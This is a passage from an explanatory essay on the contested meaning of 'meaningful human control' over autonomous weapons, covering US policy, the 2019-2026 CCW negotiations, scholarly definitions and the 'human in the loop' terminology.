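The United States has its own wording, slightly older than Article 36's. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, requires designers to enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz and Scharre list some of the measures that support this requirement, including realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits on operation, protection against tampering, and training. The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include some defensive systems.

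The department revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase. It slightly changed the definition of an autonomous weapon system, from one that needs no further intervention "by a human operator" to one that needs none "by an operator". Sari (2026), a scholar of international law, quotes the revised definition in a working paper.

In a 2018 paper for the GGE, American officials explained that they preferred "appropriate" because no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon, mission and environment. They preferred "judgment" to "control" because an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still approve its suggestions by reflex. In their view, automation can also help to carry out a human judgement. For example, a missile that homes in on the target its crew selected may hit it more accurately than one they steer by hand.

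This argument is strongest against people who think that control means manual operation, which none of the four definitions above requires. Article 36 also worried about operators who press a button by reflex, and it used "meaningful" to exclude that kind of control. The practical difference is that the directive lets the US military decide what is appropriate, whereas Article 36 wanted states to agree on the necessary elements.

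Article 36 preferred "meaningful", but accepted that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" could serve the same purpose, and that each would be vague until states specified the control they required. It thought that "appropriate" tied the requirement to context and that "effective" and "sufficient" tied it to outcomes. It saw "meaningful" as a more general word that suggested something human rather than administrative or technical.

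"Appropriate care" comes from the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023. Under the declaration, states should ensure that their personnel exercise such care in all military uses of AI, including software that only advises people. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* was written to support Canada's leadership of a working group on the declaration. It interprets appropriate care as requiring commanders and operators to make conscious decisions for the particular context, informed by the system's function, their training on it and their knowledge of the target.

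That is close to Horowitz and Scharre's first two components. "Care" describes what a person does, so it fits advisory software that has no trigger to control. The laws of war already require "constant care" to spare civilians, so military lawyers know the word. But a commander can take care with a weapon and still be unable to stop it, as the major was.

### What states agreed in 2019 and 2026

States began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in May 2014, and "meaningful human control" was a major theme of that first meeting. The phrase does not appear in the eleven guiding principles that the convention's members adopted in 2019. Those principles state that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and that "human-machine interaction" should ensure compliance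 with international law. The word "control" appears in the requirement that weapons operate "within a responsible chain of human command and control", where it has the military sense of who gives orders to whom.

The phrase "control and judgement" became more prominent once the GGE began drafting elements of an agreement. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft treated human control and judgement as essential to the use and effects of these weapons. The December 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By July 2026, the draft required "human judgement and control" in paragraph 36 and listed specific measures to achieve it.

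During the last session, which began on 31 August 2026, "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement". "Human" can apply to both nouns in the first version but only to "judgement" in the second, so a reader has to find out elsewhere whose control is meant. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to attach "human" to both words. According to UN transcripts, Greece's delegate preferred the initial wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercised the control, and Turkey's delegate used the new order shortly before the group adopted its report.

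The adjective was one of several points in dispute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the adopted report for affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but said that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version no longer mentioned design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also referred only to international humanitarian law (the laws of war), whereas an earlier version had covered all international law.

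These deletions removed much of the detail that the definitions of control depend on. Predictability, reliability and transparency are the first of Roff and Moyes's elements, and explainability is close to transparency. The ICRC's working paper had called the draft's requirements on testing, predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. Reuters reported in The Straits Times (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*) that Washington had sought flexibility, including on the exercise of human judgement. The United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international rules.

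The word "meaningful" appeared in neither the December 2025 wording nor the phrases that delegates debated in September. The title of a side event during the final session included the phrase "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

The group did agree on a description of the weapons themselves. Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair recorded that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also recorded that a particular enemy formation picked out by personnel counts as a "specific group of targets", but that the description still covers a system that is given a class of objects and decides which of them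 to attack. The description would therefore cover the major's weapon, because she told it to look for howitzers in general.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari called the description a mixed success. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends useful but unnecessary data to a missile battery. The adopted text requires only that the components are "operating together". The chair said the meaning had not really changed. Sari was not convinced, because in a network of sensors and weapons, the part that finds the target may change from one attack to the next. States may then find it hard to determine in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon and therefore needs a legal review.

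Turkey also qualified its agreement. Its delegate said that "control and human judgment" did not create new legal standards, and that "must" in the text reflects obligations each state already has. A state with few relevant treaty obligations could therefore accept the text without taking on new ones.

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. More than 95 countries favoured a treaty during the conference, according to figures from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots that Anews reported. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

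*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank during the final night. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument with a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering the wording "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

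Løvold, who supports a treaty, attributes the final objections to Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. He says the United States shares responsibility for weakening the text earlier. Anews also says the United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies partly on Reuters, names both countries and Israel. The talks took place largely behind closed doors, and of these three sources, only Løvold describes who objected to which words.

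Under the compromise, the governmental experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form it should take. It could become a binding protocol, but nobody has promised that. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome an achievement after more than ten years of discussion. (Anews reports give his surname as both Thorneycroft and Thoni.) Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called the conference a missed opportunity.

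### Cars, surgery and hiring

Researchers began using "meaningful human control" outside the arms debate long before states had agreed on any text. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied tracking, the condition that a system respond to human reasons, to cars that people and software take turns to drive. They ranked reasons by how close they are to the action. A driver's wish to brake now is very close, her plan to get home is further away, and society's interest in safe roads is further still. A car can respond to some of these reasons and not others. If a drunk driver tells his car to speed up and it doesn't, it is responding to a more distant reason instead of the nearest one. On this view, a woman who reads a book while her car drives her across town may have meaningful control, because the car is following her plan.

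Surgery raises a similar problem, with less time to respond. In 2019, Fanny Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues examined how a surgeon's role changes as robots go from copying hand movements to performing parts of an operation. A surgeon who guides the instrument controls each cut, but one who approves a plan and watches the robot carry it out must catch mistakes in time to prevent injury, much like the fail-safe actor in Amoroso and Tamburrini's account of weapons.

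For AI in general, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned tracking and tracing into four properties that developers could aim for, and illustrated them with automated vehicles and hiring software. First, people should specify the morally acceptable conditions for using a system. Second, the people and the software should have compatible models of the task and of each other. Third, a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A recruiter who has to answer for a shortlist would therefore need permission to change it and enough time to read the applications the software rejected. Fourth, there should be clear links between what the software does and the actions of people who know they are responsible for it.

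## Why has no definition of "meaningful human control" settled?

People who complain that "meaningful human control" (MHC) has no definition may mean that nobody can define the phrase, or that people can define it but readers will still give the word "control" its other meanings. Smith made only the second claim.

The first claim is hard to defend, because several exact definitions exist. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), a preprint on software that attacks computer systems, turns MHC into a weighted score. The score depends on how well a state understands a system (weight 0.25) and can predict its actions (0.25), and on whether the state can override those actions in real time (0.30), has time to intervene (0.10) and can audit decisions afterwards (0.10).

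Even a definition this exact leaves room for disagreement about the weights. Suppose a weapon scores 0.9 for understanding, 0.8 for prediction and 0.9 for auditing, but 0 for override and time because nobody can reach it after launch. Its weighted total is 0.515. If 0.20 of the weight moves from override to understanding, the total rises to 0.695. With a pass mark of 0.6, whether the weapon counts as under human control therefore depends on the choice of weights. The preprint describes its weights as illustrative and reports finding no published study that had asked people what the weights should be.

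Two papers provide better evidence for Smith's claim. Roff and Moyes's 2016 briefing described control as something exercised before, during and after a weapon's use. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on soldiers and robots, defined meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them. It proposed replacing the phrase, partly because control in that sense conflicts with the benefits of autonomy.

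### Three ambiguous words

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) summarises an analysis by the philosopher Scott Robbins, who examined the phrase word by word. "Meaningful" can describe the control, but it can also describe the human. For example, someone with no medical training is not a suitable person to supervise software that reads X-rays. The word can also describe what people control, such as decisions about what is good or beautiful.

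"Human" can mean a system's designer, its operator, the person it makes decisions about, or a government. It can also describe a style of control, as when chess commentators distinguish human moves from computer moves. In that sense, a machine could exercise "human control" by responding to reasons as a person would. "Control" can apply to a system's training data, its inputs, its outputs, the settings in which people use it, or people's idea of a good life.

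The first word has three readings and the other two have five each, which gives 75 combinations, although many make little sense. Robbins used the list to show how many kinds of control people can lose, not to find the true combination.

His analysis supports Smith's claim but not the stronger one, because each reading is clear once somebody spells it out. It also explains little of the dispute over weapons, because specialists who share a reading still disagree. As Robbins observed, participants in that debate mostly use one narrow reading, in which an operator has meaningful control over what the system does.

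### One formula for every weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, argue that no definition has settled because people have looked for a single formula. They consider the Dutch government's approach, in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack, too permissive. It may work when planners have already located the target on a map, but not when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity among civilians. A strict formula would be too restrictive, since it could ban established missile defences such as the American Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome.

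Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what? | When would it be acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
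| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | For targets that planners have already identified, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks while a person can abort | For defending sites or vehicles with people in them |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never |

A weapon that loiters, learns or operates in a swarm would need a higher level of human control, because it is harder to predict.

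A similar problem affects a list that the UN Secretary-General compiled from states' submissions in 2024. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, discusses it in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). The list includes the ability to change a system's mission and to interrupt or deactivate it. A munition that nobody can recall would meet neither requirement, although it is relatively easy to establish who is accountable for launching it.

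Given these difficulties, a one-sentence definition may not suit every weapon, but a longer one still could. The difficulties also help explain the delay, because states would have to agree on each exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to write the exceptions down. The United States also rejects a single level of control, but wants to keep the level flexible.

### Where to set the threshold

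People can agree on what control requires and still disagree on how much of each element is enough. The cyber weapons preprint cites a study in which Verdiesen and Dignum convened separate panels from the military, foreign policy, campaign groups and industry. The values the panels chose most consistently for autonomous weapons were human oversight or control, predictability and accountability. The study did not measure how much weight each value should have.

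Zamani describes three approaches to meaningful human control (MHC). Some people treat it as a moral imperative that protects human dignity, others as an operational test of whether people make the main decisions, and others as a way to ensure that armies obey existing law. If a weapon distinguished soldiers from civilians better than any person could, it might satisfy the third group and still be unacceptable to the first.

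Zamani also finds two uses of the phrase in Article 36's original 2013 paper. Article 36 first asked the British government to commit to meaningful control over individual attacks, and then asked it not to develop systems that could attack without such control. The first request concerns how people use weapons, while the second limits which weapons may be developed. A demanding threshold therefore restricts an army more in the second case, because it can rule out a whole weapon rather than one way of using it.

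Disagreement about the threshold supports neither claim. A government that wants a weapon and a campaign that wants to ban it can each write a clear definition, and each may reject the other's definition because it understands what that definition means.

### Control spread over many people

A designer decides what a weapon's sensor can recognise, a commander decides where and when to use the weapon, and an operator releases it. Elke Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that agency in such a system is distributed across the people and the machinery. The software influences its users because it determines what they see and how quickly they must respond. She therefore treats the operator as part of the system rather than as someone who controls it from outside.

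Because control is spread across several people, two people who insist on "human" control may have different humans in mind. This also makes a definition harder to write. A definition that mentions only the operator misses choices the designer made years earlier. Under one that adds up everyone's share, there may be plenty of control even though no one could have prevented a particular strike. The phrase can still be defined, and drafters could address these problems by giving each role its own duties.

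### "Contrôle" and "maîtrise"

Smith noted that the words for "control" in other languages may reflect subtle differences in how people think of it. In French, "contrôle" has traditionally meant checking (the "contrôleur" on a train inspects tickets), while "maîtrise" means mastery. These two words roughly match Smith's distinction between checking and commandeering.

Official texts, however, do not consistently pair the English "control" with the French "contrôle". The English version of the 1968 road traffic convention uses "control" for two separate duties of drivers. The French version requires a driver to have "le contrôle" of the vehicle in one and to remain its "maître", or master, in the other. The EU's AI Act requires "human oversight" in English and "contrôle humain" in French. In French, the "controller" of personal data is the "responsable du traitement", the person responsible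 for the processing.

As Smith suggested, translation adds to the competing meanings of "control." The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is equally authentic in six languages, so a new protocol would need a suitable term in each. But French has two words where English has one, which should make a precise definition easier to draft. Translation also can't explain why Article 36 and the Pentagon disagree, since both write in English.

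### Vagueness that states can share

Amoroso and Tamburrini list "constructive ambiguity" among the reasons for the phrase's success. Diplomats use this term for wording that opposed parties can accept because each reads it in its own way. In *Magnifying human confusion*, her 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Heather Roff reports that Moyes privately called meaningful human control a "political concept" meant to bring states to the negotiating table.

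A UN transcript shows that in September 2026 Turkey accepted the same words as Greece but put its own narrower reading on record, much as this explanation predicts.

If states can agree on the term because it is vague, defining it would endanger the agreement. This explanation assumes that a definition is possible, since states would have little reason to avoid one that nobody could write. Vagueness also doesn't preserve agreement indefinitely. Nathan Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, suggests that official drafts probably dropped "meaningful human control" because some states considered it too politicised.

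Ambiguity has probably helped states to keep talking, but it has also made it easier for them to put off a decision. Its defenders can argue that a strict definition in 2014 might have driven away the military powers that any effective agreement needs. But the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026 (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Roff welcomes the continued interest in MHC but wrote that she had not seen much clarity result from it.

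### The cluster munition and the loitering weapon

A definition may depend on whether a machine starts an attack or only limits one that a person has started. Smith used cluster munitions to show how unclear that difference can be. A basic cluster munition scatters small bombs (submunitions) that may explode at any time and on anyone. In an advanced version, each submunition searches for a single target and can destroy or deactivate itself. The pilot who drops it could not make the attack more indiscriminate even if she wanted to. This looks like a machine restricting a human attack, which seems desirable and compatible with meaningful human control.

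Smith then added further restrictions. A submunition might switch itself off near a building that its map marks as a hospital, or when it detects a small person. It might explode only when a vehicle with certain characteristics passes. With that last restriction, it waits for something that fits a description and then attacks, much like the Harpy, which searches for radars and seems to start the attack itself.

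Suppose there are six tanks, thirty cars and four tractors in an area. One weapon is instructed to attack every vehicle except cars and tractors, and another is instructed to attack only tanks. If both work properly, they hit the same six tanks. A rule that allowed machines to exclude targets but not to choose them would permit the first weapon and ban the second.

The two weapons are equivalent only as long as the lists cover everything in the area. If an ambulance arrives, the first weapon attacks it because it is neither a car nor a tractor, while the second does not. A weapon with a list of what not to attack is therefore more dangerous when something unexpected appears than one with a list of targets, although it sounds more restrained.

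What the pilot could lawfully have done without the machine also matters. If everything in the area belonged to the enemy army, she could have bombed all of it, and the software only spared some of what she was entitled to attack. If families were in the cars, she depended on the software to distinguish soldiers from civilians, as the law requires. Smith noticed a related danger that someone who trusts a machine to restrict an attack may be more willing to start one, and so give the machine more authority.

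The case shows that a definition cannot rely on the difference between starting and restricting an attack. Drafters can still use other facts, such as how long and over how large an area the weapon operates. Both weapons would probably get the same classification under the experts' 2026 description of autonomous weapons, because each attacks a class of objects rather than a specific group of targets.

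### Machines that restrain people

Smith also worried that endorsing human control too broadly would make it harder to require machines that restrain people. The phrase as he understood it leaves room for a machine's veto, but people already tend to favour human discretion, and he feared the phrase would strengthen that tendency.

His examples were mostly analogies. When he wrote, cars generally lacked speed limiters and alcohol locks, although these could substantially improve road safety. According to an expert he quoted, the US Strategic Air Command generally resisted technical safeguards on nuclear weapons early in the Cold War because they might make the weapons harder to use. If software someday distinguishes civilians from fighters better than soldiers do, similar resistance to technical limits could obstruct a rule requiring weapons that block certain shots.

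Smith acknowledged a serious objection to such a rule, which is that a weapon that failed to recognise a real threat could leave a soldier unable to defend herself. A Canadian lorry driver made a similar complaint about a compulsory speed limiter. In 2015 Ontario's appeal court accepted that the limiter put him in danger in some situations, but upheld the requirement as reasonable.

MHC's supporters do not ask for the result that Smith feared, and Smith gave no example of anyone using the phrase to oppose a safeguard. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on other autonomous weapons. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch sought a ban on systems that inherently lack such control. Neither proposal would ban a lock on a gun.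 Sharkey, whom Smith quotes, wanted advanced weapons with "greater humanitarian impact". Peter Asaro, another supporter, wrote that if machines could recognise civilians better than people can, armies should use them to assist soldiers.

Some tension remains, because Asaro wanted technology to help people apply the law without eliminating their judgement, and a lock that a soldier cannot override eliminates her judgement about that shot. Stop Killer Robots told the experts in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that chains of command and control "must always be human". The campaign was discussing responsibility, but an army could quote those words against a rifle that blocks a shot an officer has ordered. Drafters could avoid most of this risk by requiring a human decision for any attack while allowing a machine to prevent one.

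### Open standards in law

Defenders of the phrase can accept that it is vague and still think it useful. Courts have long applied "reasonable care" without a formula for how often a shop must mop its floor. The laws of war prohibit attacks that would cause "excessive" civilian harm and require "feasible" precautions. The weapons convention's protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, which still leaves most of the decision to judgement. Congress also deliberately left "control" undefined in securities law.

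This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a rule needs an exact definition. But courts gave "reasonable care" much of its content through many decisions, in which the losing side usually had to pay. Courts seldom rule on weapon design. A state's own lawyers review its new weapons, and other states may never learn what those lawyers decided or why.

Zamani therefore doubts that MHC can work as a test on the battlefield. He thinks it is more useful as a structural framework, in which people keep authority through legal reviews, design standards and safeguards before deployment. Under this approach, published reviews or agreed examples could partly clarify what MHC requires, as court decisions do for "reasonable care". Without them, each government would mostly judge its own compliance.

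### No hand on the trigger

Roff replies that both critics and supporters have misunderstood "meaningful human control". She says the phrase refers to processes and rules that people create and govern, and never meant direct physical control of a weapon. Nobody has had such control over any weapon, from slings to nuclear missiles, after its release. She finds talk of humans in, on or near "the loop" unhelpful for the same reason. Preferring an unguided bomb to a more accurate system just because a human pressed the button could also cause more harm.

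Roff argues that "meaningful human control" and the American "appropriate human judgment" mean essentially the same thing, because both place legal duties on people rather than weapons. American military doctrine already distinguishes positive control, which ensures that forces carry out authorised instructions, from negative control, which prevents unauthorised use. Commanders also have authority to delegate some tasks. Roff thinks the real dispute is about which tasks they may delegate to a machine, and that people often present it as a dispute about technology, dignity or law.

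Her history is only partly convincing. Article 36's original conditions required a human operator to take a positive action to start each attack, though they didn't require anyone to steer the weapon after launch. In a 2016 passage that Wood quotes, Human Rights Watch wrote that people should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". So some supporters wanted more than sound institutions. Roff's complaint also supports Smith, because Roff helped develop the concept and explained what it meant, yet people continued to read "control" as physical control.

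### Limits set before launch

Wood goes further and argues that a person can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can guide or stop after launch. Suppose a weapon recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration, but cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. Its user has several ways to limit what it can do:

- She can choose a model with a short range or a small warhead.
- She can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working.
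- She can require all its sensors to agree before it attacks, or load a list of markings that it must never strike.

Each measure rules out some possible outcomes. Wood, following Sean Welsh, distinguishes the "policy loop", where people set the rules, from the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. The measures put the user in the policy loop, even though nobody is in the firing loop. Wood thinks meaningful human control depends on the policy loop, and he describes the weapon as extending its user's will.

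He contrasts this with software that recommends targets to a person who defers to it. That person may approve every strike but have very little control. A human decision before each attack therefore does not guarantee control, and careful planning may provide more control than such a decision does.

Wood also accuses some definitions of being a "ban in disguise". A rule that people must directly control every individual attack could ban established missile defences, and even non-autonomous weapons that release several warheads. His own argument is also limited, because he assumes competent users and armies that act in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

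Amoroso and Tamburrini would disagree, because a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human involvement falls under their fifth level, which they never accept. They point out that the conditions justifying a launch may change while the weapon is searching. Wood replies that longer times and distances require more extensive precautions. This reply is persuasive for a ten-minute search of an empty field, but much less so for a search of several hours in a place where civilians come and go.

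Wood also says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the weapon, though not over where the bullets land, and is using the weapon negligently. If he is right, MHC over a weapon rules out very little, and the law on negligence has to rule out the careless attacks that Article 36 meant the word "meaningful" to exclude. Limits set before launch can give a person real control over an attack, but only if they are tight enough for the place and time.

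### Which disputes are only about words?

A dispute is verbal if it disappears when both sides explain what they mean without using the disputed word. The dispute over Greece's preference for "human judgement and control" was largely verbal, since its delegate accepted the new word order once it was clear who exercised the control. Human Rights Watch told the experts that the characterisation of a system mattered more than the term. Part of the dispute between "meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment" is also verbal, if Roff is right about what the two phrases require, but explaining the terms would not settle whether each army may decide for itself what is appropriate.

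Wood and someone who denies that the blind shooter has control could also be disagreeing only about the meaning of "control". Both can agree that the gun fired when the shooter pulled the trigger, that he could not know where the bullets would land, and that he was wrong to shoot.

Other disputes would remain whatever the wording. Russia and the United States say existing law is enough, while others want new rules to close gaps in accountability, as Reuters reported in ThePrint in March 2026. This disagreement affects even where a phrase appears. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair moved "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from a part of the draft about existing obligations to one about obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move made the unchanged phrase look more like a new duty. A UN transcript shows that the chair also noted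 objections to "shall" when he explained why he had removed a much-debated paragraph. A state that objects to "shall" may not want to be bound, however clearly the text defines control.

Schwarz raises a different problem in *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog. She doubts that people can keep enough control over AI-supported weapons to act as moral agents. Even with a legal definition, they would still tend to trust a computer's answer without looking for contradictory evidence, might be unable to understand how it reached that answer, and might have only seconds to respond.

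Some of her doubts depend on facts that may change. She accepts that training and experience might help people to question a machine, and experiments could measure how much they help. That evidence would not settle the dispute over delegation, because someone who believes that a person must make every decision to kill would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

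## What do "in the loop" and "under human control" leave out?

People who want human control over a machine often ask for a human "in the loop". The phrase comes from engineering, where a person is in a control loop if her actions change the process and the results affect what she does next.

### From a circuit to a position

*Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes the engineering sense of "in the loop", in which the operator is a component of an automated control process. She supervises the process, handles exceptions and helps optimise and maintain it. Simulation builders use the phrase in much the same way. A trainee in a flight simulator is in the loop because her movements change the simulated flight, and the display then affects her next movement. In either case, engineers could check whether the person is in the loop by disconnecting her and seeing whether the process runs differently.

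In the debate on weapons, "the loop" came to mean a series of decisions. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report on killer robots sorted weapons by whether a person was in, on or out of the loop. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher credited that report with starting a lively legal debate about taking humans "out of the loop" when weapons select and attack people. Scharre and Horowitz used similar labels, according to Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*.

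These labels describe a person's position relative to a decision, but don't require her to learn the result. An officer who approves a strike and never learns whom it killed is "in the loop", although an engineer would call her part of the process open-loop.

"In the loop" gained more meanings in AI policy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes three traditions that have merged. In aviation, the human in the loop prevents harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, she authorises important actions; and in machine learning, her responses help train the model. Someone who clicks "approve" while an AI agent books her holiday may be doing all three. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that computer scientists use the phrase both for a person who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring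 program's recommendation.

The Centre for Military Ethics' *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, part of a training tool for Britain's Ministry of Defence, also lists people "over", "beside" and "after" the loop. It notes that this language is common in discussions of human control but does not appear in formal British or American doctrine. In the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen accuse policymakers of adopting "on the loop" to distance people from machines. That may be true of some governments, but Human Rights Watch, a fierce critic of autonomous weapons, used the same labels.

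"Under human control" is even vaguer than "in the loop" because it doesn't specify where the person is. The Centre quotes a British policy that repeats a defence minister's 2013 promise and calls such control "an absolute guarantee of human oversight and authority". The Centre adds that it is therefore essential to understand where and when that control starts and finishes.

Neither phrase tells a reader:

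- which loop the person is in;
- what she can see;
- how long she has;
- what she can change;
- what happens if she does nothing.

### A missile and a warship

The advanced medium-range air-to-air missile (AMRAAM) entered service in 1991. As the Centre for Military Ethics describes it, a pilot finds another aircraft on her radar, decides it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined part of the sky, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates how to intercept it. The Centre concludes that the pilot is in the loop if "the loop" means the decision to launch, but not if it means guiding the missile to the target.

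The engineering and policy senses of "in the loop" give opposite answers here. The missile's guidance is a feedback loop, since its radar measures where the target is and the missile corrects its course. The pilot has no part in that loop and is "in the loop" only in the policy sense, because the missile doesn't launch until she decides to launch it. The difference matters if the missile hits an airliner instead of a bomber, because the error could be in her decision, if she misidentified the target, or in the guidance loop, where she could not intervene, if the missile's radar picked up the wrong aircraft.

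Aegis, which defends US Navy ships against missiles and aircraft, shows that a person's position can also change from one moment to the next. Brookings' *In the Loop* lists four modes:

| Mode | What do people do? | What does the system do? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-Automatic | Judge, with the system, when and at what to shoot | Works with them on those judgements |
| Automatic Special | Set priorities, such as bombers before fighters | Decides how to carry them out |
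| Automatic | Receive data | Works without them |
| Casualty | Nothing specified | Does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit |

Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, explains that commanders combine different kinds of control over Aegis for different threats, depending partly on where the ship is. An officer could be approving shots at aircraft while the system is allowed to fire at missiles without her approval. Whether Aegis has a human in the loop therefore depends on the threat and the settings.

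### Fifteen seconds

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, describes an imaginary strike in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area. It predicts that the vehicle will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds and requests authorisation to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants.

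Although the drone requested authorisation, it was set to fire if the operator didn't answer. A planner had already authorised it to strike in remote areas. The operator's hesitation therefore used up the time in which she could have stopped it. If the drone had been set to hold fire without an answer, her hesitation would have let the vehicle go. A spokesman could truthfully say that a human was supervising the drone, or even that it had requested her permission, without mentioning that it would fire without an answer.

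Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful control, since designers and planners made important choices long before the operator acted. She also points out that the display can influence the operator's decision. An operator may respond differently to a screen that reports a 95% probability that a target is hostile than to one that emphasises the 5% probability that it is not.

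Davidovic argues that testing a weapon together with its operators can make their approval a weaker check. When the combination performs badly, developers often change the display or the training. She imagines a program that identifies targets more accurately than people do, but that testers distrust whenever lights flash in a corner of the screen. The developers remove the lights, and the testers agree with the program more often. If the program is right, this makes the weapon more accurate. Operators still have to approve each target, but their agreement says less about whether the program is right, because the developers adjusted the display until operators agreed.

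### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux think the spatial metaphor "obscures more than it reveals". They replace it with the person's causal role in a decision and the time at which she can affect it. Their two main categories keep the old names but have stricter definitions:

- A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. They compare her to a gate.
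- A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but she can prevent, change or override a decision or the process itself. They compare her to a switch.

People on the loop can act at three times. In synchronous control, they can intervene before a particular decision takes effect. In asynchronous control, they review decisions afterwards and change how the system will behave in future. In anticipatory control, they set limits in advance and can revise them after seeing how the system behaves, since a choice that nobody can revisit counts as design rather than control.

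The operator of Trabucco's drone seemed to have to approve the strike, but the drone fired by default and she could prevent the strike only by rejecting it in time. She therefore had synchronous control. The planner who had authorised strikes in remote areas had anticipatory control, provided the planner could revise the authorisation. On a well-known scale of automation, the computer acts at level 5 if a person approves, and at level 6 unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. The move from level 5 to level 6 is one more step towards autonomy on the scale, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the person has.

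A switch isn't necessarily enough for oversight. One paper defines a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process and intervene, and is in a position to do so, to reduce the risks from AI substantially. An operator with a few seconds and a single alert would probably not qualify, and neither would a clerk who has to approve every decision but doesn't read them. The weak point in this definition is "substantially", and the paper concedes that it is difficult to set a threshold.

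Which category applies also depends on which process somebody has in mind. In one of their examples, a car needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, sets its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before she could react. She is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. She has anticipatory control over emergency braking if she can adjust its sensitivity. Anyone applying the scheme has to specify a process, but the scheme has no rule for which process matters.

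Baum and Laux also distinguish between two ways a person can reach her judgement with a computer's help. They call the arrangement complementary when she could still judge without the computer, as a judge who reads a computer's risk score can still form a view from the case file. They call it hybrid when she could not make the same judgement alone, as with a surgeon who sees the boundaries between tissues only through a computer overlay. They warn that hybrid reliance can erode the independence that an overseer needs. The operators in Davidovic's example may be moving towards this kind of reliance.

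### Queries that can change the result

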